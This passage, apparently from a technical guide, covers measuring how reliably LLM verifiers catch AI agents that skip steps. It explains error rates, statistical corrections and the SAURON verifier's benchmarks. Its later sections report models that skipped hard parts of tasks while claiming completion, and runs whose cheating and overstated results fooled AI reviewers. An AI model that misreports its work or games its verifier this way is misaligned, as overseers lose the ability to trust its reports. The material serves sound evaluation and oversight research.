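Raw agreement is misleading when agents carry out nearly every step. In the table below, the first verifier passes all steps without checking them. The second is the charity's verifier. The third has the same error rates as the second but judges an agent that skips half its steps.

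| Verifier | Steps skipped | Raw agreement | False accepts | False rejects | Precision | F1 | MCC | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 50 of 1,000 | 95% | 100% | 0% | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Charity's verifier | 50 of 1,000 | 93% | 20% | 6% | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same error rates | 500 of 1,000 | 87% | 20% | 6% | 93% | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The verifier that does nothing has the highest agreement. Its MCC is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero, but by convention it is set to 0. In the arithmetic study, a detector that did nothing would also have had higher agreement than the real one. The detector for repeated calculations agreed with the reviewer on 82.7% of traces, but one that always answered "no" would have agreed on 93%, because the reviewer found no genuine check in 75 of the 81 traces. The real detector's kappa was 0.29.

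The last two rows of the table show that precision, F1, MCC and kappa all depend on how often the agent skips steps. The two error rates don't depend on this if the steps are equally hard to judge, so an evaluator should always publish them. F1 also depends on which class is treated as positive. If the charity's evaluator computed F1 for the executed steps, it would be 0.96 instead of 0.53, and the verifier that passes everything would score 0.97.

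A single score also doesn't show which way a verifier errs. In *ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), agents explored a simulated world to work out its hidden laws. A language model read each agent's notes and judged whether they stated a certain finding and whether they tied it to actual observations. Three experts jointly labelled 51 cases. The judge's kappa was 0.88 on the first question and 0.75 on the second, but it made opposite kinds of error. On the first, it credited the finding in 3 of the 27 cases where it was absent and never missed it where it was present. On the second, it missed 5 of the 16 real ties to evidence and never credited one that was absent.

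### Uncertainty

A catch rate of 40 out of 50 is only an estimate. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of skipped steps and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson 95% interval is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 50, the interval for the catch rate is about 67% to 89%, so the false-accept rate could be from 11% to 33%. With 160 of 200 caught, the interval narrows to 74% to 85%. A verifier that catches all 50 could still have a true false-accept rate of about 7%.

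The false-accept rate is measured only on skipped steps, so adding thousands of executed steps to the test set makes only the false-reject rate more precise. Estimates are least precise for small groups. The verifier caught two of the ten skipped reading steps, for example, and the interval for its catch rate runs from 6% to 51%.

The interval is also wider if the evaluator labels only some of the passed steps. In a sample of 180 of the 900 passed steps, 2 turned out to have been skipped. The Wilson interval for that share is 0.3% to 4.0%, or between 3 and 36 missed steps among all 900. Since the verifier caught 40 skipped steps, its catch rate could be anywhere from 53% to 93%. Sampling saves 720 labels, but an evaluator who needs a precise false-accept rate has to put most of the remaining effort into the passed steps.

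All these calculations assume that errors are independent, but errors on steps from the same run usually aren't. An agent that stops halfway may leave ten steps undone, and a verifier that detects the stop will catch all ten. To allow for this, the evaluator can draw whole runs at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample, then recalculate the catch rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated rates is the interval. Adeniji and colleagues resampled whole arithmetic problems in this way, because each agent had attempted every problem twice.

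### SAURON

Of the verifiers that judge separate criteria, SAURON has been tested in the most detail. A small model first groups criteria that probably need the same evidence. For each group, a language model called the investigator searches the final state and the trace with queries that return short excerpts. It has to submit each finding as a claim, together with the exact place that supports it, and can't base a verdict on its impression of what it read.

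A separate evidence verifier then opens the location the investigator cited. A program checks exact claims, such as the value stored in a file. Another model call checks claims that need interpretation. It receives only the claim and the cited text, so the investigator's reasoning can't influence it. The investigator then proposes a verdict, and a final check accepts it only if the confirmed claims support it. If the investigator runs out of time or money, any criterion still undecided counts as unmet, with a note that evidence was missing.

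In one example, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a savings report. The report lists $1,147 in Amazon spending, but the account data in the trace adds up to $1,832.48. SAURON confirms both figures and marks the criterion requiring them to match as unmet. If the investigator cites a nonexistent source for a claim that the agent emailed the report, the evidence verifier rejects the claim.

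Sanayei and colleagues tested SAURON on 100 runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 handled such requests in a simulated set of personal data. Human annotators had labelled 2,586 criteria, about 30% of them as unmet. The researchers reported separate scores for the 411 criteria about how the agent worked (process) and the 2,175 about what it achieved (outcome). They compared SAURON with four other systems: Gandalf, which inspects the final files; Archipelago, which compares snapshots; Autorubric, which reads only the agent's final response; and the original Agent-as-a-Judge from 2024. All five used GPT-5.6 Sol. The F1 scores measure how well each system found unmet criteria.

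| Verifier | Reads the trace | F1, all | F1, process | F1, outcome | Unmet but marked met | Met but marked unmet | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | Yes | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 21 | 44 | $298 |
| Gandalf | No | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 43 | 78 | $388 |
| Archipelago | No | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 60 | 64 | $2,058 |
| Autorubric | No | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 131 | 557 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Yes | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 111 | 1,093 | $235 |

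SAURON marked about 3% of the unmet criteria as met and about 2% of the met ones as unmet. The older Agent-as-a-Judge, which agreed with experts about 90% of the time on small programming projects, marked more than half of the met criteria as unmet. This is another sign that a verifier needs testing on each kind of work. It doesn't prove that the design is bad, because the task was new to Agent-as-a-Judge and Sanayei and colleagues had to convert the traces to its format.

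The gap between SAURON and the next two systems is hard to interpret. The two human annotators disagreed on 5% of the criteria, or about 130, before the senior annotator settled the labels. SAURON differs from the final labels on 65 criteria. When a verifier differs on so few, its score depends partly on how one person resolved the disputes.

The researchers repeated the comparison with seven other models, all from 2026, including Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3. SAURON had the highest F1 of the five systems with every model, ranging from 0.91 to 0.96. With the cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, it scored 0.91 and cost $7.80 for all 100 runs. An evaluator with a small budget would probably do better to spend it on more human labels than on a more expensive verifier.

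Removing the trace lowered SAURON's F1 by 0.15, by far the largest effect of any change the researchers tried. They measured this on a set of 860 decisions, 354 of which came from runs with planted failures or their clean counterparts. Many of those failures are visible only in the trace, and Gandalf scored 0.92 on the full set without one, so the loss on ordinary work is likely to be smaller. Accepting the investigator's claims unchecked lowered F1 by 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. Putting the whole trace into the investigator's context raised F1 by 0.01 but tripled the cost.

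#### Planted failures

For another test, Sanayei and colleagues edited recorded runs to create 637 pairs, 49 for each of 13 kinds of fault. Each pair has a version with the fault and a clean control from the same run. For example, they imitated a skipped step by deleting a successful tool call and its result from the trace, and a silent write failure by removing from the final state a value that a tool had reported saving.

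| Verifier | Faults judged correctly | False alarms on clean controls |
|---|---|---|
| SAURON | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric, given the trace | 84% | 13% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 78% | 42% |
| Gandalf, given the trace | 74% | 7% |
| Archipelago | 58% | 50% |

The 97% isn't purely a catch rate, because in four of the 13 kinds the right answer on the faulty run is "met", for instance when the criterion states that the agent did something forbidden.

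SAURON did worst on actions in the wrong order. Its score, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, was 0.69 there and at least 0.90 on every other kind of fault. Autorubric scored 1.00 on wrong order once it had the trace. But Autorubric and Gandalf did badly when the trace and the final state contradicted each other, so having both sources is evidently not enough if the verifier doesn't compare them. When a stored value didn't match the one the agent had reported, Autorubric scored −0.94, Gandalf −0.27 and SAURON 0.90. The negative scores mean that Autorubric and Gandalf raised the alarm more often on clean runs than on faulty ones. For silent write failures, Autorubric scored −0.20, Gandalf −0.10 and SAURON 1.00.

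#### The 65 disagreements

The researchers reviewed all 65 criteria on which SAURON and the human labels differed. For 62 of them, the difference came from how the criterion was read, not from what the evidence showed.

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| SAURON read a requirement too literally | 34 |
| SAURON read a prohibition too broadly | 14 |
| SAURON read a requirement too generously | 6 |
| SAURON misunderstood the criterion or a condition in it | 5 |
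| Both found no violation but recorded it in opposite ways | 3 |
| SAURON ran out of budget | 2 |
| SAURON missed a violation | 1 |

One criterion required the report to give the next Amazon Prime billing date as May 22, 2026. The report said "May 22", which the annotators accepted but SAURON did not. Another criterion required the agent to recheck its data after a follow-up question that the user never asked. SAURON was more lenient than the annotators when it accepted separate debt payments of $1,470 and $570 for a criterion that asked for the total of $2,040.

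SAURON marked 21 unmet criteria as met. Fourteen of them were prohibitions, for which "met" means that the agent did the forbidden thing, so SAURON was too strict in those cases as well. It gave the agent undeserved credit in only about seven of the 65.

The researchers classified the disagreements themselves and could see SAURON's explanations as they did so, which may have made its readings look more reasonable. But work on a different verifier supports the same conclusion. Over 32 experiments, Rosset and colleagues improved their verifier from almost no agreement with people to a kappa of about 0.7, and they attribute roughly half of the gain to better-written criteria. An evaluator whose verifier disagrees with the labels should therefore check the wording of the criteria before changing the verifier.

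#### Limits

The 2,586-criterion test and the planted-failure test used runs from only one executing agent, Opus 4.8, in one domain and in English. The researchers did not systematically test whether a verifier favours agents built on its own model family. They also warn that an agent could still mislead the verifier by writing text meant to influence it. The criteria come from human-written rubrics, whereas the agent writes the steps of its own plan, which are often vaguer. The result on process criteria is probably the best available guide to step-by-step verification, but evaluators would still have to confirm it on their own agents' plans.

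### Scores from other benchmarks

TRAIL tests whether a verifier can find real errors in traces without being told which step to look at. It contains 841 errors in 21 categories. Its strictest score, joint accuracy, is the share of errors for which the verifier names both the location and the category. In May 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on web-research traces and 5% on software-repair traces.

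Newer models alone haven't improved much on this. When Sanayei and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the benchmark's original instructions, it scored 22% and 4%, although they matched locations slightly differently. SAURON with the same model scored 44% and 10%. It found the right location in 73% and 43% of cases, so much of the difficulty is in choosing among categories that can overlap. A verifier with one question per planned step doesn't have to choose among them.

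TRAIL is less helpful for measuring how well a verifier finds a particular kind of error because, as Deshpande and colleagues acknowledge, many categories have very few examples. Formatting mistakes and ignored instructions make up 353 of the 841 errors, while the categories with very few examples include failures of outside services, which are among the most damaging errors.

AJ-Bench, by Shi and colleagues, contains 516 runs from 155 tasks. As a judge with tools, GPT-5-mini on its low reasoning setting had an average F1 of 0.72, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.77. Both models are from 2025. SAURON's 0.96 measures something different from these scores, so the gap doesn't show that SAURON is far better.

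| | AJ-Bench | SAURON's main test |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge decides | Whether a whole run succeeded or, in web research, whether one item is right | Whether the agent met one criterion |
| What F1 measures | Finding successes | Finding unmet criteria |
| Source of the labels | People, checking scripts and a vote of six models, depending on the task | Two annotators and a senior one |
| How F1 combines results | Average over seven types of task | All criteria together |
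| Models used as judges | 2025 | 2026 |

Judging a whole run is harder, since one overlooked mistake makes the verdict wrong. The scores also have different baselines. If half of the runs succeeded, a judge that accepted everything would have an F1 of 0.67 for finding successes. If 30% of criteria are unmet, a judge that failed everything would have an F1 of 0.46 for finding unmet criteria. AJ-Bench's file and database runs are roughly balanced between successes and failures, so GPT-5-mini with tools, which scored 0.68 and 0.67 on them, did about as well as it would have by accepting every run.

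A fair comparison would require testing both systems on the same runs with the same model. In their survey, You et al. compared five agentic judges this way on three shared benchmarks and found uneven gains. Those benchmarks mostly test whether a judge picks the answer people prefer, and You et al. call for separate tests of how reliably a judge looks for evidence. AJ-Bench remains useful for comparing variants of one judge. Giving GPT-5-mini more time to reason raised its score from 0.72 to 0.76, but a further increase lowered it to 0.74. Allowing more tool calls consistently helped in the task types tested.

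### Tests that need few human labels

An evaluator who can afford only a few dozen labels can still learn a good deal from four cheaper tests.

| Test | What the evaluator does | What it measures | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted failures | Removes or spoils the evidence for a step in a finished run | How often the verifier catches faults of that kind | Faults that nobody thought of planting |
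| Clean controls | Gives the verifier the same run without the fault | How often it fails work that was fine | Correct work done in an unusual way |
| Empty runs | Gives the verifier the untouched starting folder and a report that claims success | Whether it believes the report or credits old files | Partly done or badly done steps |
| Repeated verdicts | Has the verifier judge the same steps again | How often its verdict changes | Mistakes that it makes every time |

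Planted failures are most useful for kinds of steps that agents rarely skip, because the evaluator can create as many examples as needed. However, an edited run can still meet the criterion. If the evaluator deletes the action that opened invoice 17 but the agent opened it again later, the step is still done. Sanayei and colleagues therefore excluded a run if another successful call used the same tool with the same input. They also changed a value in the final state only if it appeared there exactly once.

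Edited runs may still be easier or harder to verify than real ones. If the step where an agent opened an invoice is deleted, the trace may still contain totals that the agent could have learned only from that step. An agent that really skipped the step would have had to work without them. A verifier might notice the contradiction, or might take the totals as evidence that the agent read the invoice.

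The evaluator can avoid this by planting the fault while the agent works, as Adeniji and colleagues did with their calculator, but the agent may then correct the fault. On arithmetic problems, five models used the wrong value in only 11% of the cases where the detector could tell whether they had. On a chemistry task whose numbers they couldn't calculate on their own, they used it in 63%. The evaluator therefore has to check whether each fault survived before counting it as one the verifier should have caught. Planting faults at fixed points also helps. If every action has the same chance of a fault, agents that take more actions get more faults, and those agents are often the ones that were already struggling.

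Clean controls, which are runs without planted failures, are necessary because a verifier could catch every planted failure by failing every run. In SAURON's test, Agent-as-a-Judge judged 78% of the faults correctly, compared with Gandalf's 74%, but it also raised false alarms on 42% of the clean runs. Controls tend to be easy, however, because the evaluator picks runs with clear evidence. A verifier with a low false-alarm rate on them may still wrongly reject many runs in which the agent saved a file under an unexpected name.

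For an empty run, every verdict should be "not executed" except on steps that require no change and steps that the verifier can't decide without a trace. Li and colleagues used a version of this test in their simulated world. Some agents received a document that described part of the hidden laws, so the researchers gave the judge notes that only repeated the document. The judge found no evidence behind any of the five findings the document covered. Li and colleagues recommend keeping such controls, which must score zero, and setting the scoring rules before reading any results.

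Running a verifier twice on the same steps gives a minimum for its error rate without any labels. When one verdict is "executed" and the other is "not executed", one of them must be wrong, so the verifier's average error rate is at least half the rate at which its verdicts change. The tool-use judge's verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks, so its average error rate was at least 7%. Setting the randomness to zero doesn't prevent such changes. When Adeniji and colleagues ran agents twice under identical conditions at that setting, the two answers were equally right or wrong for 99.0% of questions with one model and 92.1% with another.

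Taking a majority vote over repeated runs removes some of these errors. Rosset and colleagues' verifier can run its last stages several times in parallel, take the median score for the agent's work, and decide by majority whether the task succeeded. If each of three passes is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. But a verifier that misreads a criterion will usually misread it on every pass, and voting won't correct that error. Even a verifier whose passes always agree could have any error rate, so the evaluator still needs some human labels, preferably for steps on which all the passes agreed.

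## How verifier errors change conclusions about an agent

If a verifier passes 72.5% of an agent's steps, the share the agent actually carried out may be higher or lower. The difference depends on how often the agent skips steps, how often the verifier passes skipped steps, and how often it rejects completed ones. An evaluator who knows the verifier's two error rates can calculate the true share.

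### From the true rate to the pass rate

Let *p* be the true share of steps that the agent carried out, *r* the false-reject rate and *f* the false-accept rate. Leaving aside undetermined verdicts, the verifier passes a share 1 − *r* of the executed steps and a share *f* of the skipped ones. Its overall pass rate is therefore

*q* = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Suppose the agent carried out 700 of 1,000 steps, *r* is 5% and *f* is 20%. The verifier passes 665 of the 700 executed steps and 60 of the 300 skipped ones, which makes 725. Solving the equation for *p* gives a correction:

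*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (1 − *r* − *f*).

Here that is (0.725 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.70, the true rate.

Statisticians call the denominator, 1 − *r* − *f*, Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that passes skipped steps as often as executed ones. At 0, the pass rate doesn't depend on what the agent did, so it can't be corrected. In the example, *J* is 0.75 and the pass rate can only vary between 20% and 95%.

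| True share of steps executed | Pass rate at *r* = 5%, *f* = 20% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0% |
| 50% | 57.5% |
| 70% | 72.5% |
| 80% | 80.0% |
| 95% | 91.3% |
| 100% | 95.0% |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the error in the measured pass rate changes direction when the true pass rate *p* equals *f* / (*r* + *f*), where *f* is the false accept rate and *r* is the false reject rate. That threshold is 80% here, so agents below it look better than they are and agents above it look worse. At exactly 80%, the measured pass rate is right even though 8% of the verdicts are wrong, because the false accepts and false rejects cancel out. A verifier's pass rate that matches human graders' is therefore poor evidence that its individual verdicts are correct.

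A very accurate verifier distorts an average only slightly. SAURON's error rates in its main test were about 3% and 2%. With those error rates, a true rate of 70% would appear as 69.5%. The same errors matter much more when an evaluator counts rare failures or whole plans.

### Comparing agents

If the verifier has the same error rates for two agents, the errors shrink the gap between them. Subtracting one agent's equation from the other's gives

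*q*₁ − *q*₂ = (*p*₁ − *p*₂)(1 − *r* − *f*).

With *J* at 0.75, a true lead of 12 points appears as 9. The ranking stays the same, but the evaluator needs roughly 1.8 times as many steps (1/0.75²) to detect the lead with the same confidence. An evaluator may therefore find "no significant difference" only because the verifier was too inaccurate to show one.

Unequal errors can reverse the ranking. In this example the false-reject rate is 5% for both agents.

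| | Steps executed | False-accept rate | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 10% | 78.0% |
| Agent B | 70% | 40% | 78.5% |

Agent B carried out fewer steps but gets the higher score. A single verifier can have false-accept rates this far apart if the agents skip different kinds of steps. The charity's verifier missed 5% of skipped file changes and 80% of skipped reading steps. If 7% of the steps agent A skips are reading steps and the rest are file changes, the verifier's false-accept rate for A is about 10%. If 47% of the steps agent B skips are reading steps and the rest are file changes, the rate for B is about 40%.

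The agents' reports can have the same effect. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes one researcher's experience with AI reviewers of other agents' work. Runs that cheated and overstated their results sometimes looked better to the reviewer than runs that accomplished more, occasionally even when it was told exactly what kind of cheating to look for. These are impressions from hard tasks, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have replaced. If the pattern is general, a verifier that reads the agent's write-up will have its highest false-accept rate on the agents with the least honest reports.

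An evaluator can test whether a verifier's errors differ between agents by using labels from each agent. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to decide whether titles recommended by four language models existed in a catalogue. The judge came from the same company as one of the models. Its net error was −4.1 points on that model's titles and −3.9 on the others', so there was no sign of favouritism. But errors in opposite directions partly cancel in a net figure. The judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, which together moved the rate by only 4 points. For step verdicts, it is safer to compare *r* and *f* separately.

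### Counting rare failures

Suppose an agent skips only 2% of its steps, and the verifier again has a false-reject rate of 5% and a false-accept rate of 20%. Out of 1,000 steps:

- The agent skips 20, and the verifier flags 16 of them.
- The agent carries out 980, and the verifier wrongly flags 49 of them.

The verifier flags 65 steps, but only 16 of them, about a quarter, were skipped. An evaluator who counts every flagged step as skipped reports a skipping rate of 6.5%, more than three times the true rate.

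Catching more of the skipped steps would do little to make the verifier's flags more reliable. Even if it caught all 20, only 29% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false-reject rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise that share to 62%. Even at SAURON's error rates, about half of the flags would be false.

Having a second verifier check the flagged steps can remove many of the false flags. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it confirms about 13 of the 16 correct flags and 2 of the 49 false ones, so about 84% of the remaining flags are correct. If it repeats 60% of the first verifier's false flags, 29 of them remain and only about 30% of the remaining flags are correct. When there are this few flags, people should read all of them.

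### Whole plans

A small error rate per step becomes a large one when an evaluator asks whether an agent completed its entire plan. If the verifier wrongly marks 5% of executed steps as not done, and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes all ten steps of a perfectly executed plan is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In the other 40%, it wrongly rejects at least one step.

The next table shows how this changes with the length of the plan. The last two columns are for an agent that carries out each step with 90% probability, and the false-accept rate is again 20%.

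| Steps in the plan | Agent that skips nothing: plans passed in full | 90% agent: plans really completed | 90% agent: plans passed in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 59% | 51% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 26% |
| 20 | 36% | 12% | 7% |

In the second column, the agent appears to get worse at long plans, although it never skips a step. Verifier errors of this size would exaggerate the steep decline that Oota and colleagues found, but they could explain only part of it.

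The share of failed steps doesn't show whether the agent or the verifier made the errors. A constant 5% of failed steps at every plan length could come from a verifier that is wrong 5% of the time or from an agent that skips 5% of its steps. To tell which, the evaluator has to label some of the failed steps in both short and long plans. The verifier's error rate may also rise with plan length, because a longer run has a longer trace to search.

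False accepts also distort plan-level results. The 90% agent skips at least one step in about one in five of the ten-step plans that the verifier passes in full.

All these figures change if errors are correlated. Suppose the verifier's false rejects come entirely from runs in which it can't open the working directory and so marks every step as failed. The false-reject rate is still 5%, but only 5% of perfectly executed plans have a step marked as failed. If half the runs have a false-reject rate of 10% and the other half have none, 33% of perfectly executed plans have at least one step marked as failed.

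Errors can also be spread more evenly across plans than chance would produce. Suppose every ten-step plan has one reading step, which the verifier wrongly fails half the time, and the verifier never wrongly fails the other nine. The average error rate is again 5%, but half of the plans contain a wrongly failed step. The average error rate per step is therefore not enough to predict errors in whole plans. An evaluator who publishes a rate of completed plans should have people label some complete plans and measure the verifier's error rate on those plans directly.

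### Correcting the pass rate

The correction formula comes from medicine. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive for a disease is a bad estimate of the share who have it, and derived a correction. Lee and colleagues apply the same correction to language-model judges. The evaluator labels a sample of steps, estimates *r* and *f* from it, and uses them to correct the pass rate on the much larger set of unlabelled steps.

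*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes an alternative that does not require estimating the two error rates. In the labelled sample, the evaluator takes the verifier's pass rate minus the rate people found, then subtracts that difference from the verifier's pass rate on the unlabelled steps. Suppose people label 200 random steps from the first example and find that the agent carried out 140, while the verifier passed 145. The verifier's pass rate is 2.5 points too high, so the estimate is 72.5% − 2.5% = 70%.

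A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight to give the verifier:

*p̂* = *h* + λ(*q*ᵤ − *q*ₗ).

Here *h* is the share of labelled steps that people marked as executed, and *q*ᵤ and *q*ₗ are the verifier's pass rates on the unlabelled and labelled steps. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The method chooses the λ that gives the most precise estimate, so λ is close to 0 for a bad verifier.

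#### How many labels it takes

A corrected rate is less precise than the raw one, because the error rates are themselves estimates. For the Rogan-Gladen correction, Lee and colleagues give a standard error of approximately

√[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *p*²*r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁] / (1 − *r* − *f*),

where *n* is the number of unlabelled steps, *m*₀ the number of labelled steps that the agent skipped and *m*₁ the number that it carried out. Dividing by *J* magnifies all three sources of uncertainty. For prediction-powered inference, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a variance that, in the same symbols and with *m* labels in all, is

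*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + [(1 − *p*)*f* + *pr* − (*p* − *q*)²]/*m*.

The table applies these formulas, and the corresponding ones for PPI++ and for human labels alone, to the first example, with 1,000 unlabelled steps and a random labelled sample. Each entry is the distance, in percentage points, from the estimate to either end of its 95% interval.

| Labelled steps | Human labels only | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered inference | PPI++ |
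|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.7 | 11.2 | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| 200 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| 500 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 3.1 |

The interval for the raw pass rate is only ±2.8 points wide, but it is centered on the wrong value. The entries assume that steps are independent, so real intervals will be wider when errors cluster within runs.

With 200 labels, the Rogan-Gladen correction is no more precise than ignoring the verifier and using the labels alone, and with 500 it is less precise. The correction uses the labels only to estimate the verifier's error rates, and discards their direct evidence about the agent. Chen and colleagues proved that prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the correction in large samples if the labelled items are a random subset.

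Lee and colleagues worked out when their correction for a judge's errors beats using human labels alone, assuming unlimited free verdicts from the judge and many human labels. If the judge's two error rates are equal, the correction can help only when each is at most about 15%. At 10% each, it helps only if the true rate being estimated is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on a set of human preferences between chatbot answers was accurate enough for the correction to help, though one was accurate enough on an easier set.

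When a correction is useless, it is usually because too few cases were labelled. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could have been anywhere from zero to almost 10%. Most of the uncertainty came from estimating the false-positive rate on 32 people without the virus.

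The formula can also return impossible values. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one catalogue had only three labels for titles that weren't in it, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero. Changing a negative rate to zero hides the problem, which is that the error rates don't fit the data. The evaluator should collect more labels instead.

How the interval is calculated also matters. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's original interval performs poorly and that several common alternatives treat the error rates as known. Lee and colleagues use a later method that adds two imaginary verdicts, one right and one wrong, to each group of labels. In their simulations with 200 labels, its 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

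If the only question is whether an agent meets a threshold, such as carrying out 90% of its steps, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) offers a statistical test that accounts for the judge's estimated error rates and limits the risk of a false alarm. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) has a version of its correction for judges that are more reliable on some groups of items than others, which could suit a verifier that is less reliable on steps where the agent reads something.

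None of these corrections is much use for an agent that skips 2% of its steps. In a random sample of 200 labeled steps, only about four would be skipped steps, and the Rogan-Gladen interval would be about ±5 percentage points. Labeling every step the verifier flags and a random sample of those it passes is better.

#### What each correction assumes

In its basic form, prediction-powered inference requires the labelled steps to be a random sample of the steps being evaluated. Suppose an evaluator instead labels 100 executed and 100 skipped steps, to have enough skipped ones. The verifier passes 57.5% of this sample, but only 50% were executed, so the method subtracts 7.5 points from the verifier's 72.5% pass rate across all steps. It estimates that 65% of steps were executed, when the true figure is 70%. Weighting each label by the inverse of its step's probability of being chosen removes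 the error.

The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 70%, because it requires only that the two error rates be the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues show that this makes it more robust when the share of correct items changes. An evaluator can estimate *f* from planted failures, but this relies on the big assumption that the verifier catches them as often as real ones.

Error rates estimated on one agent can give badly wrong results when reused for another. Correcting B's 78.5% with A's error rates gives (0.785 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 80.6%, but B's true figure is 70%. The corrected score is further from the truth than the raw score and still wrongly ranks B ahead of A, which has 80.0%, yet it looks more trustworthy because someone has corrected it.

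Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions, and a larger model judged the answers. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge.

| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
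| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the judge's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Applying the same error rates to both models more than doubled the mistake in the raw verdicts, because the correction divides any mismatch by *J*. Separate rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead.

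Mathematics is the more worrying case because the shared correction produced a clear lead for the wrong model, even though the difference in *J* (0.40 versus 0.52) was small enough to be due to chance. Finding no significant difference in *J* therefore does not guarantee that a shared correction will rank two agents correctly, especially when they are nearly tied. The judge was poor compared with a verifier that inspects files, and the same mismatch would distort the comparison less if *J* were near 1.

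Labelling steps from both agents would correct the ranking of A and B. With 200 randomly chosen labelled steps and 1,000 unlabelled steps for each agent, prediction-powered inference would put A ahead by 10 points, plus or minus about 7. That is precise enough to show that A is better, but the size of its lead remains uncertain.

### From "not executed" to laziness, deception or sabotage

Even a correct verdict of "not executed" only describes what happened. Suppose the charity's agent left 20 of its 60 invoices unopened. Before anyone calls it lazy or dishonest, the evaluator should rule out more ordinary explanations:

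- The verifier may be wrong. If skipping is rare, this may be the likeliest explanation for any single flag.
- The agent may have been unable to do the step, for instance because the files were damaged or it lacked permission.
- It may have run out of time or of room in its context window.
- It may have had a good reason to drop the step, such as finding that the 20 files were copies.
- It may have misunderstood the step, or thought it was done because a script or a subagent had reported success.

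Each accusation then needs evidence of its own.

| Charge | What it implies | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Laziness | The agent could have done the step but stopped short | It had the tools, permission and room to continue, and it does the step when that is its only task |
| Deception | The agent gave a false account although it had the facts to give a true one | A statement in its report, and an earlier tool result or piece of reasoning that contradicts it |
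| Sabotage | The agent did worse on purpose | It does the same step well elsewhere, and its failures follow a pattern that serves some aim and disappears when the aim does |

A statement that contradicts an earlier result isn't enough to show deception in the strong sense (an intention to mislead), because the agent may have lost track of that result. Evidence of intent might be reasoning in which the agent plans the false statement, or false statements that it makes only when told that nobody will check.

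Reruns can separate some of these explanations. The evaluator could give the charity's agent only the 20 unopened invoices. If it reads them all, it was able to read them. The evaluator could then repeat the full job with a larger context window, and again with a notice that somebody will check every invoice. If only the larger window helps, the agent probably ran out of context. If only the notice helps, the agent was already able to do the work. Each version needs several runs because an agent's behavior varies between runs.

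Redwood Research's essay shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. Opus 4.5 often left out the trickier parts of large tasks and claimed to have finished. It frequently stopped just before its context window was full, which suggests that it was running out of space. But Opus 4.6, which has a million-token window, tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, so lack of space can't be the whole explanation. When asked directly whether they had followed the instructions completely, the models usually admitted at once that they had not. This is evidence against a determined attempt to deceive, but it also suggests that the information was available to the models when they wrote their reports.

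The essay's author doubts that this is intentional sabotage and suspects that training rewarded work that looked complete on tasks that are hard to check. The author still considers the behaviour a serious form of misalignment. This reading is reasonable, but it rests on one person's experience, and the author acknowledges that it is often unclear whether a failure reflects a lack of ability.

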